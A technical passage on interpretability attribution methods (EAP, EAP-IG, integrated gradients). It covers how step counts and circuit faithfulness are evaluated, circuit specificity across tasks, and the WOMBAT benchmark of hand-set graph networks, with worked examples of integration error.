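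Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects from a single gradient. It multiplies the difference between a connection's two values by the gradient at the original sentence. As with other methods that use a single gradient, the estimate can be close to zero if the output is saturated.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, brought in integrated gradients to solve this problem. Their method, EAP-IG, moves the input embeddings from the altered sentence x′ to the original sentence x and averages the gradients on the way. The score of a connection from component u to component v is

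(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and altered sentences, L is the loss, and the derivative is with respect to the input of v. With m = 1, the formula reduces to EAP.

These scores can't be checked with the usual residual. The input embeddings move at a constant rate along the path, but values inside the network generally don't. The formula multiplies the average gradient by the total change in zᵤ, so its limit for large m is neither an exact path integral for the connection nor the exact effect of patching.

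Hanna and colleagues instead judged the step count by the quality of the resulting circuits. They call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task when all connections outside the circuit take their values from the altered sentence. They tried ten step counts from 1 to 50 on three tasks. Two steps gave a poor circuit for a task about comparing years. Circuits from three or more steps were about equally good, and they chose five steps to leave a margin.

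This test shows that the circuits had stabilised, but the scores were still inaccurate. Both EAP and EAP-IG made large errors in estimating the effects of patching, and the difference between the two methods was small in comparison. EAP-IG's ranking of all connections matched the true ranking less well than EAP's did. It generally matched better only among the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a small circuit.

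Hanna and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few steps were enough. An accurate approximation may not matter much for finding circuits, and the two sentences are probably much closer together than a photograph and a black image. The results of one of their control methods are consistent with both explanations. This control averages the gradients at the two ends of the path, which is the trapezoid rule with two points, and EAP-IG with five steps clearly beat it on only one of six tasks. The control could well do better than EAP-IG if both were given equal compute.

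Agreement with a manually found circuit was a poor guide to faithfulness. On a task that requires naming the indirect object of a sentence, the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the manual circuit's components recovered 0% of the model's performance.

Later work suggests that a stable circuit may not be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used EAP-IG to extract circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks in five models. The circuits were consistent across examples. In the median case, 88.6% of the circuit for a single example came from components that appeared in at least half of the examples. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

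Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with RelP, a method that needs only one backward pass. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The low agreement between the methods could come from their different definitions or from numerical error. Doubling EAP-IG's step count and measuring the overlap between the new circuits and the original ones would show how much numerical error contributes.

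### Networks with known answers

An unexpected attribution from a trained network may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the network has learned an unexpected rule. *WOMBAT* removes this ambiguity with 14 graph networks whose weights the researchers set by hand. Each network detects one chemical pattern in a molecule, and none made an error on millions of test molecules. The correct explanation is therefore the set of atoms in the pattern. An atom with all-zero features can't send or receive information, so a baseline of zeros in effect represents the atom's absence.

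Each network had two versions, which differed in their final operation. One takes the maximum over all atoms, and the other uses products to express the same condition, that the pattern is detected at one or more atoms. Both versions classify correctly. To pass on a pattern, an attribution method had to rank every atom in the pattern above every other atom, in all the test molecules that contained it. Integrated gradients passed on 1 of the 14 patterns with the maximum and on 11 with the products. No other method passed on more than two with either version.

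This criterion is strict, since one misplaced atom in thousands of molecules counts as a failure. The contrast between 1 and 11 is still striking, because the networks make the same decisions in both cases. But integrated gradients also depend on the networks' outputs for fractions of atoms, which occur in no real molecule, and the two versions behave differently on those inputs.

A small function shows how this can mislead even when the integration is exact. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if an atom is present and 0 if it is absent, and let

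F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 4x₁(1 − x₁)x₂

For every real molecule, the second term is zero and the output equals x₁, so only the first atom affects it. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), however, the second term is positive, and the exact attributions are ⅓ for the first atom and ⅔ for the second. Two Gauss–Legendre points compute these attributions exactly, with a residual of zero, yet the second atom gets twice as much credit as the first despite having no effect on the output for real molecules.

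*WOMBAT* includes a complete network with a similar outcome. The network detects its pattern reliably, but it was designed so that integrated gradients spread the credit across the whole molecule.

A ranking can also be correct despite a large residual. In these networks, each message between two atoms is a product of values from both, so if we ignore the biases, every layer doubles the degree of the output as a polynomial in α. The deepest network has seven layers, so its output grows at least as fast as α¹²⁸. Such an output has reached only 28% of its final value at α = 0.99.

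For α¹²⁸, the right rule with 50 steps returns 2.77 times the correct total, a relative residual of 177%. But without biases, the gradients of all the features grow in the same proportion along the path, so the rule multiplies every attribution by 2.77 and the order of the atoms doesn't change. Biases break this exact proportionality, so the ranking in a real network could be wrong too.

Recomputing the attributions with many more points close to α = 1 can show why integrated gradients fail on a particular molecule. If the pattern's atoms then rank highest, integration error caused the failure. If the attributions have converged and other atoms still rank above the pattern's atoms, the exact integrated gradients disagree with the rule the network follows.
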